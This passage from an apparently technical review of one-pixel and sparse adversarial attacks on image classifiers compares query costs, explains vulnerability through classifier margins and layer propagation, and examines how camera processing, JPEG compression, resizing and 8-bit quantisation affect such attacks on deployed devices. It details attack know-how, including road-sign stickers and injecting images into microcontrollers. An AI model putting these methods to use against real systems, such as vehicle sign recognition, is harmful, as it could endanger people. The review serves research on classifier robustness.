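Roith and colleagues observe that an attacker who can make 401,408 queries on a 224-by-224 image would do better to test every corner colour at every position than to run a longer guided search. Doubling the image's width and height would quadruple the number of queries to 1.6 million. Testing only one pixel in each four-by-four block would reduce that larger number to about 100,000, but this works only if vulnerable pixels form clusters of about that size. The clusters in *AESOP* come from handwritten digits on an empty background, so they are a poor guide to large photographs.

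### What more pixels buy

An attacker who may change more pixels usually needs far fewer queries. Roith et al. and Croce et al. both attacked a VGG-16 with batch normalisation on ImageNet, at the same resolution and query limit (10,000) but on different samples of images. The best one-pixel methods succeeded on 11% of images, while Sparse-RS, with 150 pixels (0.3% of the image), succeeded on every image it attacked, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

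On the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues raised their untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53% by changing three pixels instead of one. Their targeted success rate roughly doubled, from 19.82% to 40.57%.

Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with BruSLe, another score-based attack that changes few pixels, under a limit of 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so dividing its query count by eight gives the number of pixels it tried.

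| Images and network | Attack | Pixels | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BruSLe | 10 | 98.7% | 367 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | GreedyPixel | about 40 tried | 100% | 318 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | BruSLe | 50 | 98.0% | 913 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GreedyPixel | about 120 tried | 99.9% | 980 |

GreedyPixel also relies on a substitute network's ranking, so BruSLe's results are the fairer comparison for an attacker who has only the target's scores. In those results, changing ten pixels was enough to fool the classifier on nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

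These attacks could also change each pixel by any amount. When Wang and colleagues limited every colour value to a change of 4 levels, GreedyPixel needed 1,997 queries on CIFAR-10, enough to test about 250 pixels. On ImageNet it averaged 13,152 queries and succeeded on only 60% of images.

An attacker who can change more pixels needs fewer queries because small gains add up. If changing one pixel lowers the margin by 0.5, an attacker allowed ten pixels can keep that change and look for another. An attacker allowed only one pixel has to find a single change that closes the whole margin.

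## Why can one pixel change the answer?

One pixel can change the answer if the classifier is already close to choosing another class, the pixel's colour can change a lot, and the network gives that pixel enough weight. Researchers tend to stress one condition at a time, but all three appear in one short formula for the simplest kind of classifier.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit by multiplying every input number by a weight and adding up the results. For class a,

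zₐ = wₐ₁x₁ + wₐ₂x₂ + … + wₐₙxₙ + constant

Changing input j by d changes class a's logit by wₐⱼ × d and class b's by w_bⱼ × d. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by

(wₐⱼ − w_bⱼ) × d

A colour pixel has three inputs, so its effect is the sum of three such terms. Suppose the classifier scales colour values to between 0 and 1, and the attacker recolours one pixel to change its answer from "cat" to "dog".

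| Channel | Weight difference, cat minus dog | Old value | New value | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Green | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Blue | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.42 |

The margin falls by 0.88 in total, the largest drop that changing this pixel can cause. A cat photograph with a margin of 4 drops to 3.12 and is still classified as a cat. Another with the same colours at that pixel but a margin of 0.5 drops to −0.38 and is classified as a dog. If the attacker could change each channel by only 0.1, the margin would fall by at most 0.2, and both photographs would still be classified as cats.

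With no limit on d, changing any one input whose two weights differ could flip the classification of any image. This helps explain why Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found so many critical pixels when they allowed impossibly bright values.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) also assume unlimited values in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They imagine m flat boundaries that divide the space of possible images into cells, and ask how many inputs an attacker must change to move an image from one cell to another. Raising one input pushes the image towards one side or the other of each boundary, which gives that input a pattern of m plus and minus signs. If the pattern matches the target cell, a large enough change to that input moves the image into that cell. There are 2ᵐ patterns, so with random weights, changing one input is probably enough once there are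 more than 2ᵐ inputs. CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs would be enough for 11 boundaries. For 20 boundaries, changing only one input requires about a million inputs, but in an experiment with 250 inputs, changing two reached about 35% of the cells.

Pixel colours have a limited range, so this argument better explains why a few changes suffice than why one does. On MNIST, Shamir and colleagues changed 11 pixels to make a network classify a 7 as any other digit, and found no solution with 10 pixels. But they were trying to reproduce all ten output scores of another image, which is much harder than changing the top-scoring class.

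### One large change or many small ones

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 explanation of adversarial examples is that small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a linear classifier's weights for two classes differ by 0.01 on average. Shifting each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs by 4 levels out of 255 in the harmful direction lowers the margin between the two classes' scores by about 0.00016 per input, or 0.48 in total. Changing one pixel with average weight differences can lower the margin by at most 0.03. To match the many small changes, that pixel's weight differences would have to be 16 times the average.

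Su and colleagues suggest that the accumulated effect of small changes to many pixels might not be necessary to explain why images are sensitive to small changes. They are right about the images that can be misclassified by changing one pixel. But in their comparison, an attack that changes every pixel fools about nine in ten images, while theirs fools about a third, so accumulation is still a good explanation for most of the images that the one-pixel attack doesn't fool.

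An image's distance from a decision boundary also depends on the direction of the change. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested two ImageNet networks and found that small, carefully chosen changes to all pixels fooled them on more than 93% of images. Random changes ten times as large fooled them on at most 2.5%, even with 2,000 tries per image. A linear classifier would behave similarly, because a random change to n inputs typically has about 1/√n of the effect on its score that the best change of the same L2 length has. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 1/388.

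Changing a typical pixel is no more effective than changing the image in a random direction. A single-pixel attack works only if the weights are uneven enough that some pixels matter far more than others. Knowing the size of each pixel's weights would therefore help an attacker, and a chip's power use can sometimes reveal this.

### Through the layers

Convolutional networks aren't linear, mainly because they replace negative values with zero between layers. For a small enough change to the image, the same values stay at zero and the linear formula holds. As a pixel's colour changes by a large amount, some values rise above zero and others drop to zero, which changes the effective weights.

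A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer covers a given pixel from nine positions. The VGG16 that Su and colleagues attacked has 64 such filters, so one pixel affects up to 576 values. Each later convolution widens the affected area by one position on every side, and each pooling step halves the width of the map. The table shows how the effect of a pixel near the centre of the image spreads, assuming the usual padding at the edges.

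| After convolution | Area affected, 32-by-32 image | Area affected, 224-by-224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 of 32×32 (0.9%) | 3×3 of 224×224 (0.02%) |
| 2 | 5×5 of 32×32 (2.4%) | 5×5 of 224×224 (0.05%) |
| 4 | 7×7 of 16×16 (19%) | 7×7 of 112×112 (0.4%) |
| 6 | 8×8 of 8×8 (100%) | 8×8 of 56×56 (2%) |
| 10 | 4×4 of 4×4 (100%) | 12×12 of 28×28 (18%) |
| 13 | 2×2 of 2×2 (100%) | 12×12 of 14×14 (73%) |

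In the small image, the pixel can influence the whole feature map before the halfway point of the network. A corner pixel needs more layers to do this, and the first layer's filters cover it from only four positions instead of nine.

These areas show where the change can reach, but not how strong it is there. Max pooling keeps the largest of four neighbouring values, so it discards a small rise in one of the others but passes on a value that becomes the new maximum. Large colour changes are therefore more likely to get through. Average pooling weakens the change. Network in Network, for example, ends by averaging over an 8-by-8 area, which divides a change at one position by 64. Stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, makes some pixels more influential than their neighbours. With a stride of two, a 3-by-3 filter covers some pixels four times and others only once.

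### Measuring the spread

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su measured how strongly a one-pixel change affects each layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their propagation maps compare the layer's output for the original image, Fₖ for filter k, with its output for the altered image, F′ₖ. At each position, the map shows

max over all filters k of (Fₖ − F′ₖ)

As written, the formula misses every place where the pixel raised the output, because the difference there is negative. The abstract refers to absolute differences, so the formula is probably missing absolute-value bars.

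In a successful attack, the change began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some of the differences were nearly as large as the map's original maximum. But failed attacks often looked the same. In one, the change spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52% without changing the answer. In another, though, the change faded almost completely by the last layer.

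Averages over 1,000 attempts (318 successful, 682 failed) showed no visible difference between the two groups either, except that successful pixels tended to be closer to the centre of the image.

A propagation map shows the size of each change but not its direction, so it can't distinguish changes that cancel out from changes that reduce the margin. Suppose the last layer has two features, whose weight differences for "cat" over "dog" are 1 and −1. Raising both features by 3 leaves the margin unchanged. Lowering the first by 3 and raising the second by 3 reduces the margin by 6, but the map shows the same change of 3 in each feature.

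Vargas and Su also describe an airplane image where the change spread strongly through the network but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. They take this to mean that a pixel can have a large influence inside the network and little effect on its confidence. The percentages are too rounded to show this. The reported 100% could be 99.9999%, and a fall from there to 99% lowers the log-odds by 9.2, about twice as much as the horse's fall from 99% to 52%.

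### Do neighbouring pixels work too?

Vargas and Su also attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet and on LeNet, a much older and smaller network. For each successful attack, they made the same colour change at a randomly chosen adjacent pixel, out of the eight, and then at a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, adjacent pixel | Same change, random pixel |
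|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The last two columns are percentages of the successful attacks. An adjacent pixel worked seven to ten times as often as a random one, so vulnerable pixels cluster. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than individual pixels. A receptive field is the patch of the image that feeds a given value inside the network.

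The attack failed at two thirds of the adjacent pixels, so neighbouring pixels are not interchangeable. Each position in a filter has its own weight, so the proposed explanation for the clustering, that a filter gives the same result for nearby pixels, is incorrect. But moving the changed pixel one column also moves the first layer's response one column, and pooling often puts the original and shifted responses in the same cell. That would give neighbouring pixels similar effects.

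The random-pixel result also shows that the vulnerable area extends beyond one small patch. On ResNet, 3.1% of the 1,024 positions is about 32, and only two or three of those would be immediate neighbours of the original pixel. This is an average, though, and a few very fragile images could account for much of it.

### Every pixel of a simple image

Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, made the problem small enough to test every possible one-pixel change. Their black-and-white images each showed a single line through the centre, representing a simplified surgical instrument. The task was to classify whether the line's angle was between 0° and 40°. The researchers trained 75 small networks, five for each combination of five image sizes and three angle steps. They trained each network on every image that its combination could produce, and it classified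 all of them correctly.

All 75 networks were still vulnerable to flipping one pixel, but only for lines close to 0° or 40°, where the correct answer changes. Lines well inside either class survived every flip. This is the clearest evidence that an image has to be near a boundary, because the search was exhaustive. (The published version mislabels the vertical axis of the chart showing this, which a later version corrects.)

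Most of the successful flips were some distance from the line and didn't make its angle any harder to see. The training images had only empty background in those places, so the networks never had to learn to ignore a stray dot.

Kügler and colleagues also report that a smaller share of flips succeeded in larger images, and conclude that larger images are more robust. But an 80-by-80 image has 25 times as many pixels as a 16-by-16 one, so that share would fall to a twenty-fifth even if both images had the same number of vulnerable pixels.

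### Vulnerable pixels and saliency maps

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found only a loose match between the pixels their multi-pixel attack changed and those highlighted by a saliency map. The match should have been closer if the attack simply exploited the pixels that matter most to the network. One reason for the mismatch is that saliency maps measure the effect of only tiny changes, so they can miss a pixel that has no effect until its colour has changed enough to switch on a value deeper in the network.

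In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared saliency maps from before and after an attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They were testing Vargas and Su's hypothesis that an adversarial pixel misdirects the network's attention, much as a magician draws the audience's eyes to the wrong hand. In their examples, the map for the true class hardly changed, while the map for the wrong class often shifted towards the altered pixel and sometimes away from it. An attack that made small changes to every pixel blurred the maps.

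The stable map for the true class suggests that the pixel mostly adds evidence for the wrong class and removes little evidence for the right one. But Kotyan and Vargas rely on example pictures and don't count how often each pattern occurs. A hypothesis that allows the map to shift either towards the pixel or away from it is also hard to refute. The maps show how the network's sensitivity differs after a successful attack, but not whether the shift caused the error.

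### Cats, dogs and automobiles

If the boundary explanation is right, an image should flip most easily to the class already in second place. If a cat photograph has logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and −3 for "automobile", a pixel has to close a gap of 1 to reach "dog" and a gap of 8 to reach "automobile". This fits Su and colleagues' results, in which cats flipped easily to dogs and hardly ever to automobiles.

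Similar classes probably have similar weights. This makes wₐⱼ − w_bⱼ smaller, so changing a pixel shifts the gap between their scores by less. But that gap is also smaller to begin with, which seems to outweigh the weaker effect of each pixel.

For most pairs of classes, attacks changed the label about equally often in both directions, which is expected if both classes have images close to their shared boundary. One exception was that attacks turned ships into airplanes but rarely the reverse. Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of a class's region matters. Most images in a long, thin region are near an edge and easy to push out, while a wide region can hold images far from any edge.

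Some successful attacks leave the classifier confident in the wrong answer. By changing one pixel, Su and colleagues could get a dog photograph classified as any of the nine other classes, each time with about 100% confidence. On the Kaggle images, random guesses that fooled AllConv produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 88%, compared with 60% for VGG16. These averages use the highest value from 100 guesses per image, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, single pixels seem to move AllConv's scores much further than is needed to cross a nearby decision boundary.

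### Are the colours too extreme?

Another explanation is that the network responds arbitrarily to the altered pixel because the training images contain nothing like it. Critical pixels did become more common as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan strengthened the change, but the linear formula also predicts this, whether or not the colour is familiar. Some changes also flipped the answer at the weakest setting they used.

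Pure white and bright yellow are ordinary colours in photographs, but a single pixel of either colour surrounded by very different ones is unusual. In Kügler and colleagues' images, every pixel was black or white before and after the attack, so flipping a pixel can't have worked by introducing an unfamiliar colour. However, a lone dot on an empty background was an unfamiliar pattern.

Unfamiliarity with altered images doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained classifiers on such images to defend against their multi-pixel attack, and resistance to new attacks improved by only 1–2%.

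### Larger images and more accurate networks

| Explanation | Larger images | More accurate networks |
|---|---|---|
| The image is near a boundary | No effect from size alone | Fewer successes, if margins also grow |
| The colour is extreme | No effect | Little effect |
| The change spreads through receptive fields | Fewer successes, because the pixel reaches a smaller share of each map | No clear prediction |

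Success rates are lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as the receptive-field explanation predicts, but they fall less than the difference in image size would suggest. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. *Pixle* (2022) reports that a five-pixel version of the attack succeeded on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and 47.7% of ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. ImageNet's thousand classes may partly offset the larger image size, because many of its photographs closely resemble another class, such as a different breed of dog.

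How widely a pixel's influence spreads through the network may matter less than it seems. The vision transformers that Çağatan and colleagues tested were slightly more resistant overall than convolutional networks, even though every patch in a transformer can influence every other in the first attention layer, so one pixel can affect the whole image's representation almost at once.

More accurate networks are usually harder to fool, which fits the boundary explanation. Vargas and Su's attack worked far more often on LeNet than on ResNet, and Roith and colleagues' best success rate on AlexNet was twice that on the more accurate InceptionV3. But the most accurate of Çağatan and colleagues' eight ResNet-50s was also the easiest to fool. Accuracy measures how many images are on the right side of a boundary, regardless of their distance from it, so a network can get more images right while leaving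 many of them with small margins. Grouping images by their margin and attacking each group separately would test the boundary explanation more directly.

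## Does the attack still work on a deployed device?

A single-pixel attack should still work on a deployed device if the attacker can alter the exact image that the network receives. If the attacker instead changes the original file or the scene in front of the camera, the device's processing will usually weaken or remove the change. The low-precision arithmetic of small devices probably gives little protection. However, three studies on real boards, published between 2024 and 2026, did not include a single-pixel attack, so most of these conclusions are based on simulations, related attacks and calculations.

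### Three places to make the change

Suppose a camera takes a 224-by-224 picture and the device shrinks it to 32 by 32 for its classifier. The table lists what can still weaken a one-pixel change, depending on where the attacker makes it.

| Where the attacker acts | Example | What the change still has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| After preprocessing | Altering the copy of the image in the network's input memory | 8-bit rounding |
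| Before preprocessing | Uploading an edited photograph | Compression, resizing and 8-bit rounding |
| In the scene | Putting a sticker on a road sign | Lens, sensor, camera processing and all of the above |

The published success rates mostly apply to the first row, including Su and colleagues' rate on ImageNet.

An attacker in the second row doesn't need to know how the device processes a file. If the device returns scores, each score already reflects that processing, so the search takes it into account. The search can still fail if no single pixel of the original file has a large enough effect.

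### A dot on a road sign

According to the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a change to a real object has to withstand the lens, the sensor's image processor, and differences in distance, angle and lighting.

Changes in alignment and lighting particularly weaken a single-pixel attack. Suppose a car's software detects a road sign 60 centimetres wide and resizes that part of the frame to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel then covers a square of about 19 millimetres on the sign, so a sticker of that size could change exactly one pixel if it lined up with the grid. If the sticker is half a pixel off in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four pixels and changes each by a quarter of the intended amount. The alignment shifts as the car moves, and a white sticker looks grey in the shade.

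The title of *Deceiving Traffic Sign Recognition with Physical One-Pixel Attacks* (2022), which Morshed and colleagues cite, suggests this kind of attack. In a strict single-pixel attack, a mark on the sign would change only one pixel of the image that reaches the network. It is unclear whether the experiment met that condition. A small physical mark based on a one-pixel search can still affect several pixels once a camera has photographed it.

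Fooling a researcher's own sign classifier may also be weak evidence that an attack would work on cars on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that earlier work had generally tested physical attacks only on academic models. They found that attack success did not generalise well across commercial systems. One likely reason is that these systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so fooling the classifier for a few frames may not be enough.

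An easier test is to print the attacked image and photograph it. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) summarises an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this and found that the subtler changes often stopped working. Those attacks changed many pixels slightly. A single-pixel attack changes one pixel much more, but even slight blur spreads that change over the neighbouring pixels.

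### What the camera does to one bad element

Each element of a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue. The camera estimates the two missing colours at each position from nearby elements, a step called demosaicing.

If one red element reads 200 levels too high and the camera fills the gaps by simple averaging, red rises by 200 at that position, by 100 at the four positions beside it and by 50 at the four diagonal ones. The fault becomes a soft red spot covering nine pixels, so it can't produce the sharp change to all three colours of one pixel that Su and colleagues' search can choose.

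Many cameras also try to remove such faults. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a common commercial method that treats an element as defective if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, then replaces that value using a median filter. A value of 250 among neighbours between 90 and 110 would drop to about 100.

This rule would catch most extreme values, and successful single-pixel attacks tend to use extreme colours. But it would also alter a lot of ordinary detail. In pure random noise, two elements in nine are the highest or lowest in their neighbourhood. As Sarkar and colleagues note, median filtering blurs edges, and the rule can't find several defects in the same neighbourhood.

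Other methods look for an element that keeps the same value over many frames, so they would miss a value that an attacker changes in only one frame. No correction at this stage affects an attacker who edits the finished photograph.

### Stuck, dead and hot pixels

Sensor defects can change a classifier's answer by accident. Cavey and colleagues simulated hot (white), dead (black) and stuck (randomly coloured) pixels by changing one to five randomly placed pixels in each image. They repeated each test 25 times.

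On CIFAR-10, hot pixels lowered accuracy the most, by roughly 6 percentage points from 86.92%. The loss grew about linearly with the number of defects, so one hot pixel would lower accuracy by a little over one point, or about 1.4% of the images the network had classified correctly. Su and colleagues' search fooled their networks on 23% to 35% of such images, roughly twenty times the share. The networks differ, but the gap shows how much choosing the pixel matters.

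On MNIST, stuck pixels lowered accuracy by about 30 points and hot pixels by about 45. Dead pixels had little effect because most of each image is already black. Just two defects could lower accuracy by up to 19 points, which is surprisingly high. *AESOP*'s exhaustive search on a more accurate MNIST network found a vulnerable pixel in only 2.16% of the images. Cavey and colleagues' network got 97.42% of unaltered digits right, which is low for MNIST, and it may have been unusually fragile.

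Training on images with random defects recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is useful for ageing cameras, but it doesn't show that the network would resist a pixel an attacker chose.

These tests also changed the small images directly, while a real defect affects one sensor element among millions. The phone photographs that Sarkar and colleagues used are about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. If a device averages such a photograph down to 32 by 32 pixels, each new pixel combines about 11,700 old ones. The red spot in the earlier example would change one red value by less than a tenth of a level. Real defects are more likely to matter on low-resolution sensors, or on devices that shrink images without averaging.

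### Compression and resizing

If the device compresses a photograph after an attacker edits it, the compression may remove part of the change. JPEG divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine detail.

JPEG compression represents each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each. A single bright dot contains all of these patterns. If the dot is 200 levels brighter than an otherwise uniform block, the patterns have a typical strength of 200/8 = 25, and none exceeds 50. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness uses rounding steps from 10 to 121, so many coarse patterns survive while the finest ones disappear. This leaves a fainter dot with ripples across the block. JPEG files also often store colour at half the resolution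 in each direction, which mixes the dot's hue with its neighbours'. Saving the image as a PNG avoids both problems because PNG compression is lossless.

Resizing can do more damage. To shrink a 224-by-224 picture to 32 by 32, a device can replace each block of 7 by 7 pixels with its average. If the attacker changes one pixel by 200 levels, the average changes by

200 / 49 ≈ 4 levels

Averaging reduces even a full change from black to white to about 5 levels. The edit in the earlier linear example would then lower the margin by about 0.018 instead of 0.88, which would change the predicted class only if the image was already almost exactly on the boundary.

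Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each 49-pixel block and discards the rest, so a single-pixel change reaches the classifier intact only if it is made to a kept pixel. Resizing doesn't hinder an attacker who knows which pixels the device keeps, but on average 48 out of 49 random guesses will have no effect.

Bilinear resizing, another common method, blends up to four pixels around each sampling point. Without extra smoothing, it ignores most of a large photograph.

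| Resizing method | Effect of a 200-level change | Pixels that affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 7-by-7 blocks | 4 levels | All |
| Nearest neighbour, one pixel kept per 7-by-7 block | 200 levels or none | 1 in 49 |
| Bilinear without smoothing, from 256 by 256 to 32 by 32 | 50 levels or none | 1 in 16 |

In the last row, each sampling point falls exactly between four pixels, so each pixel contributes a quarter of the sampled value. With other sizes, the weights vary across the image.

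Averaging a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels down to 224 by 224 combines about 239 pixels into one, so editing one of them changes the result by at most about one level on the 0–255 scale. To get the full effect, the attacker would have to edit the whole block, and the attack would no longer be a single-pixel attack on the file.

If the device enlarges the picture, it also enlarges the attacker's change. When nearest-neighbour resizing turns a 32-by-32 image into a 224-by-224 one, one altered pixel becomes a block of 49. Anyone reporting a success rate for "one pixel" therefore needs to state whether the attacker changed the pixel before or after resizing.

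### Eight-bit arithmetic

Small devices often run quantised networks because low-precision integers need less memory and power. *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning* (Della Torca, 2025) estimates that quantising a small CIFAR-10 network called MinNet cut its power use from 125 to 26 milliwatts. Accuracy fell from 80.08% to 78.80%.

A quantised network stores a real number r as an integer q, with

r = S × (q − Z)

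The scale S is the size of one step, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. If colours run from 0 to 1, with S = 1/255 and Z = −128, then a colour level of 200 becomes q = 72, and the formula converts it back to exactly 200/255. Image files already use 256 levels, so this conversion loses nothing from a valid single-pixel change, though its rounding would erase a change of 0.4 levels to every colour value in the image.

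The weights lose a little precision, but this barely changes one pixel's influence. Storing the weight differences from the earlier linear example (0.9, −0.4 and 0.7) in steps of 1/127 rounds them to about 0.898, −0.402 and 0.701, which changes the drop in the margin from 0.880 to 0.881. In a deep network, rounding after each layer could erase a weak effect or round it up to a full step.

Della Torca tested a version of the one-pixel attack on MinNet, using up to 97 generations of 60 candidates. The attack succeeded on 75.73% of images with the full-precision network and about 77% with the 8-bit version. Della Torca attacked only images that every version of the network had classified correctly, so the small difference doesn't come from images that quantisation alone caused the network to misclassify.

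Della Torca describes the implementation as "incremental", so it may have changed more than one pixel on some images. That could help explain why these rates are so far above those of Su and colleagues, as could MinNet's small size and lower accuracy. (The thesis gives MinNet 350,000 parameters, but the layers listed add up to 167,562.) The 8-bit network ran as a simulation on a workstation, so the test covers integer arithmetic but no camera or device.

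### Why some attacks fail on 8-bit networks

In tests of other attacks, quantisation can look much more protective. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, ran ten attacks against networks for microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and appliances. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy after four of them, compared with about 88% before any attack. For the last column, Costa and Pinto crafted the images on the full-precision network and then gave them to the 8-bit one.

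| Attack | What the attacker reads | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, images from full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack (small changes) | Scores | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Label | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

Attacking the 8-bit network directly with ZOO had no effect, but the images ZOO had crafted on the full-precision network cut the 8-bit network's accuracy by more than half. So the 8-bit network was vulnerable to adversarial images, but the direct attack failed to find them.

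ZOO estimates a slope by raising and lowering one colour value by a tiny amount h and comparing the scores:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

If both versions round to the same integers, the scores are identical and the slope is zero. Costa and Pinto found on CIFAR-10 that about 70% of the slopes they estimated were zero at full precision, compared with 88% at 8 bits.

A single-pixel search also tests one place at a time, but it usually changes the colour by dozens of levels, so rounding is much less likely to hide the effect. This fits Della Torca's result. The rounding problem described earlier could still occur if the device stores its softmax probabilities in steps of 1/256.

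Costa and Pinto also conclude from the larger changes that label-only attacks generally needed on 8-bit networks that lower precision moves images farther from decision boundaries. Single-pixel attacks may not become harder as a result, because the finding concerns changes spread over many pixels. An image can move farther from the boundary in most directions while a change to one pixel stays just as effective.

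They cite a geometric model from Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. For weights of q bits and images with n inputs between 0 and 1, it gives an average distance to the boundary of about

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2))

In Gorsline and colleagues' formula, each bit removed doubles the distance. For an MNIST image and 8-bit weights, the distance is about 0.00000013, whereas one grey level is 0.004. They call their assumptions very conservative, and the result is far too small to predict how well a single-pixel attack would work.

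The experiments used only FGSM, a gradient attack that changes every pixel value by the same small amount. Using fewer bits improved accuracy under strong attacks but reduced it under weak ones. On MNIST, the two effects cancelled out at a change of 0.01 per pixel. That threshold has no obvious equivalent for an attack that changes only one pixel.

### From a network to its quantised copy

An attacker may be able to get the full-precision version of a network, for example because the developer published it, and use it to search for a vulnerable pixel. The attack then has to transfer to the quantised copy. This should be easier than transferring to a separately trained network, since the copy has nearly the same weights.

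The main obstacle is that many attacks stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the margin to −0.3 on the original network. If rounding in the deployed copy raises that margin by 0.4, to +0.1, the attack fails. Continuing the search until the margin reaches −1 would let the attack survive larger shifts, but changing a single pixel often can't lower it that far.

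There seems to be no published transfer rate for single-pixel attacks here either. The nearest evidence comes from Costa and Pinto's tests of JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential colour values until the classifier's answer changes. JSMA changed almost every value in the image on CIFAR-10, but a far smaller share on their other two tasks, detecting people and identifying coffee plant diseases. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack in the table change most or all of the image.

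| Task and attack | Values changed | L2 length | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, JSMA | 46 | 0.81 | 0% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| People, DeepFool | 27,552 | 0.22 | 7.5% | 49.9% | 69.9% |
| People, Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 27,648 | 0.81 | 0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Coffee, JSMA | 88 | 3.54 | 0% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| Coffee, DeepFool | 123,801 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 40.6% |
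| Coffee, Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 148,330 | 2.42 | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Before the attacks, the 8-bit networks were 91% accurate at detecting people and 97% accurate on coffee plants. JSMA's images reduced their correct answers by about 46% and 71%, respectively. These reductions are substantial, but far short of the attack's complete success on the original networks.

On the people task, the dense Carlini–Wagner attack transferred almost perfectly, while the sparse JSMA attack transferred only about half the time, even though their changes had the same L2 length. A single-pixel attack may have the same weakness as JSMA, since it has even less room to push the image beyond the decision boundary. But JSMA's transfer rates are only a rough guide to those of a single-pixel attack, because JSMA uses gradients and the 46 values it changed cover at least 15 pixels.

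Costa and Pinto partly blame differences in gradient direction. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks, which would mean the gradients are unrelated. This is hard to believe, because PGD, a dense gradient attack, worked equally well on both networks at every strength they tested. The comparison may contain an error.

### Tests on real boards

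Costa and Pinto ran their experiments on a microcontroller board and supplied the images digitally. Two other studies also used real boards but tested only dense attacks.

In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) used FGSM to create adversarial images on a powerful computer. They reported that the attack also worked on an ESP32 microcontroller and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

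Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assumed an attacker with temporary physical access who bypasses the camera, sends images straight to the processor and sees only the predicted label. They used 50,000 queries to train a substitute network that agreed with the target on about five images in six, then attacked the substitute with FGSM and PGD. When each colour value could change by at most 8 levels, PGD lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

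They argue that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures don't support this, because PGD lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit network and by 44.6 points on the full-precision one. The difference is that some competing attacks do badly on 8-bit networks.

They also found that real devices of this kind rarely reveal class probabilities, which matters more for a single-pixel attacker. Without those scores, the attacker would have to guess using labels alone, find the pixel on another copy of the network, or recover the scores through a side channel.

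Query speed also matters on a deployed device. Huckelberry and colleagues measured the average query time on three boards and estimated that 50,000 queries would take 3.4 hours on the slowest and half an hour on the fastest. This table gives rough times for single-pixel searches at those speeds, using the earlier query counts for AllConv.

| Search | Queries | Slowest board | Fastest board |
|---|---|---|---|
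| Every corner colour at every position (32 by 32) | 8,192 | 33 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average successful search | 16,000 | 65 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total per success, including failed searches | 178,000 | 12 hours | 1.8 hours |

An attacker who owns the same model of device could easily wait that long, but the search would be too slow to fool a working camera in real time because the scene would change before it finished.

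None of these three studies ran the full attack on a physical device. Such a test would run the search on a phone, single-board computer, programmable chip (FPGA) or edge accelerator, changing one pixel and recording the device's output. The studies' boards could support this, because injecting images digitally already gives the attacker control of individual pixels.

### Changing the image inside the chip

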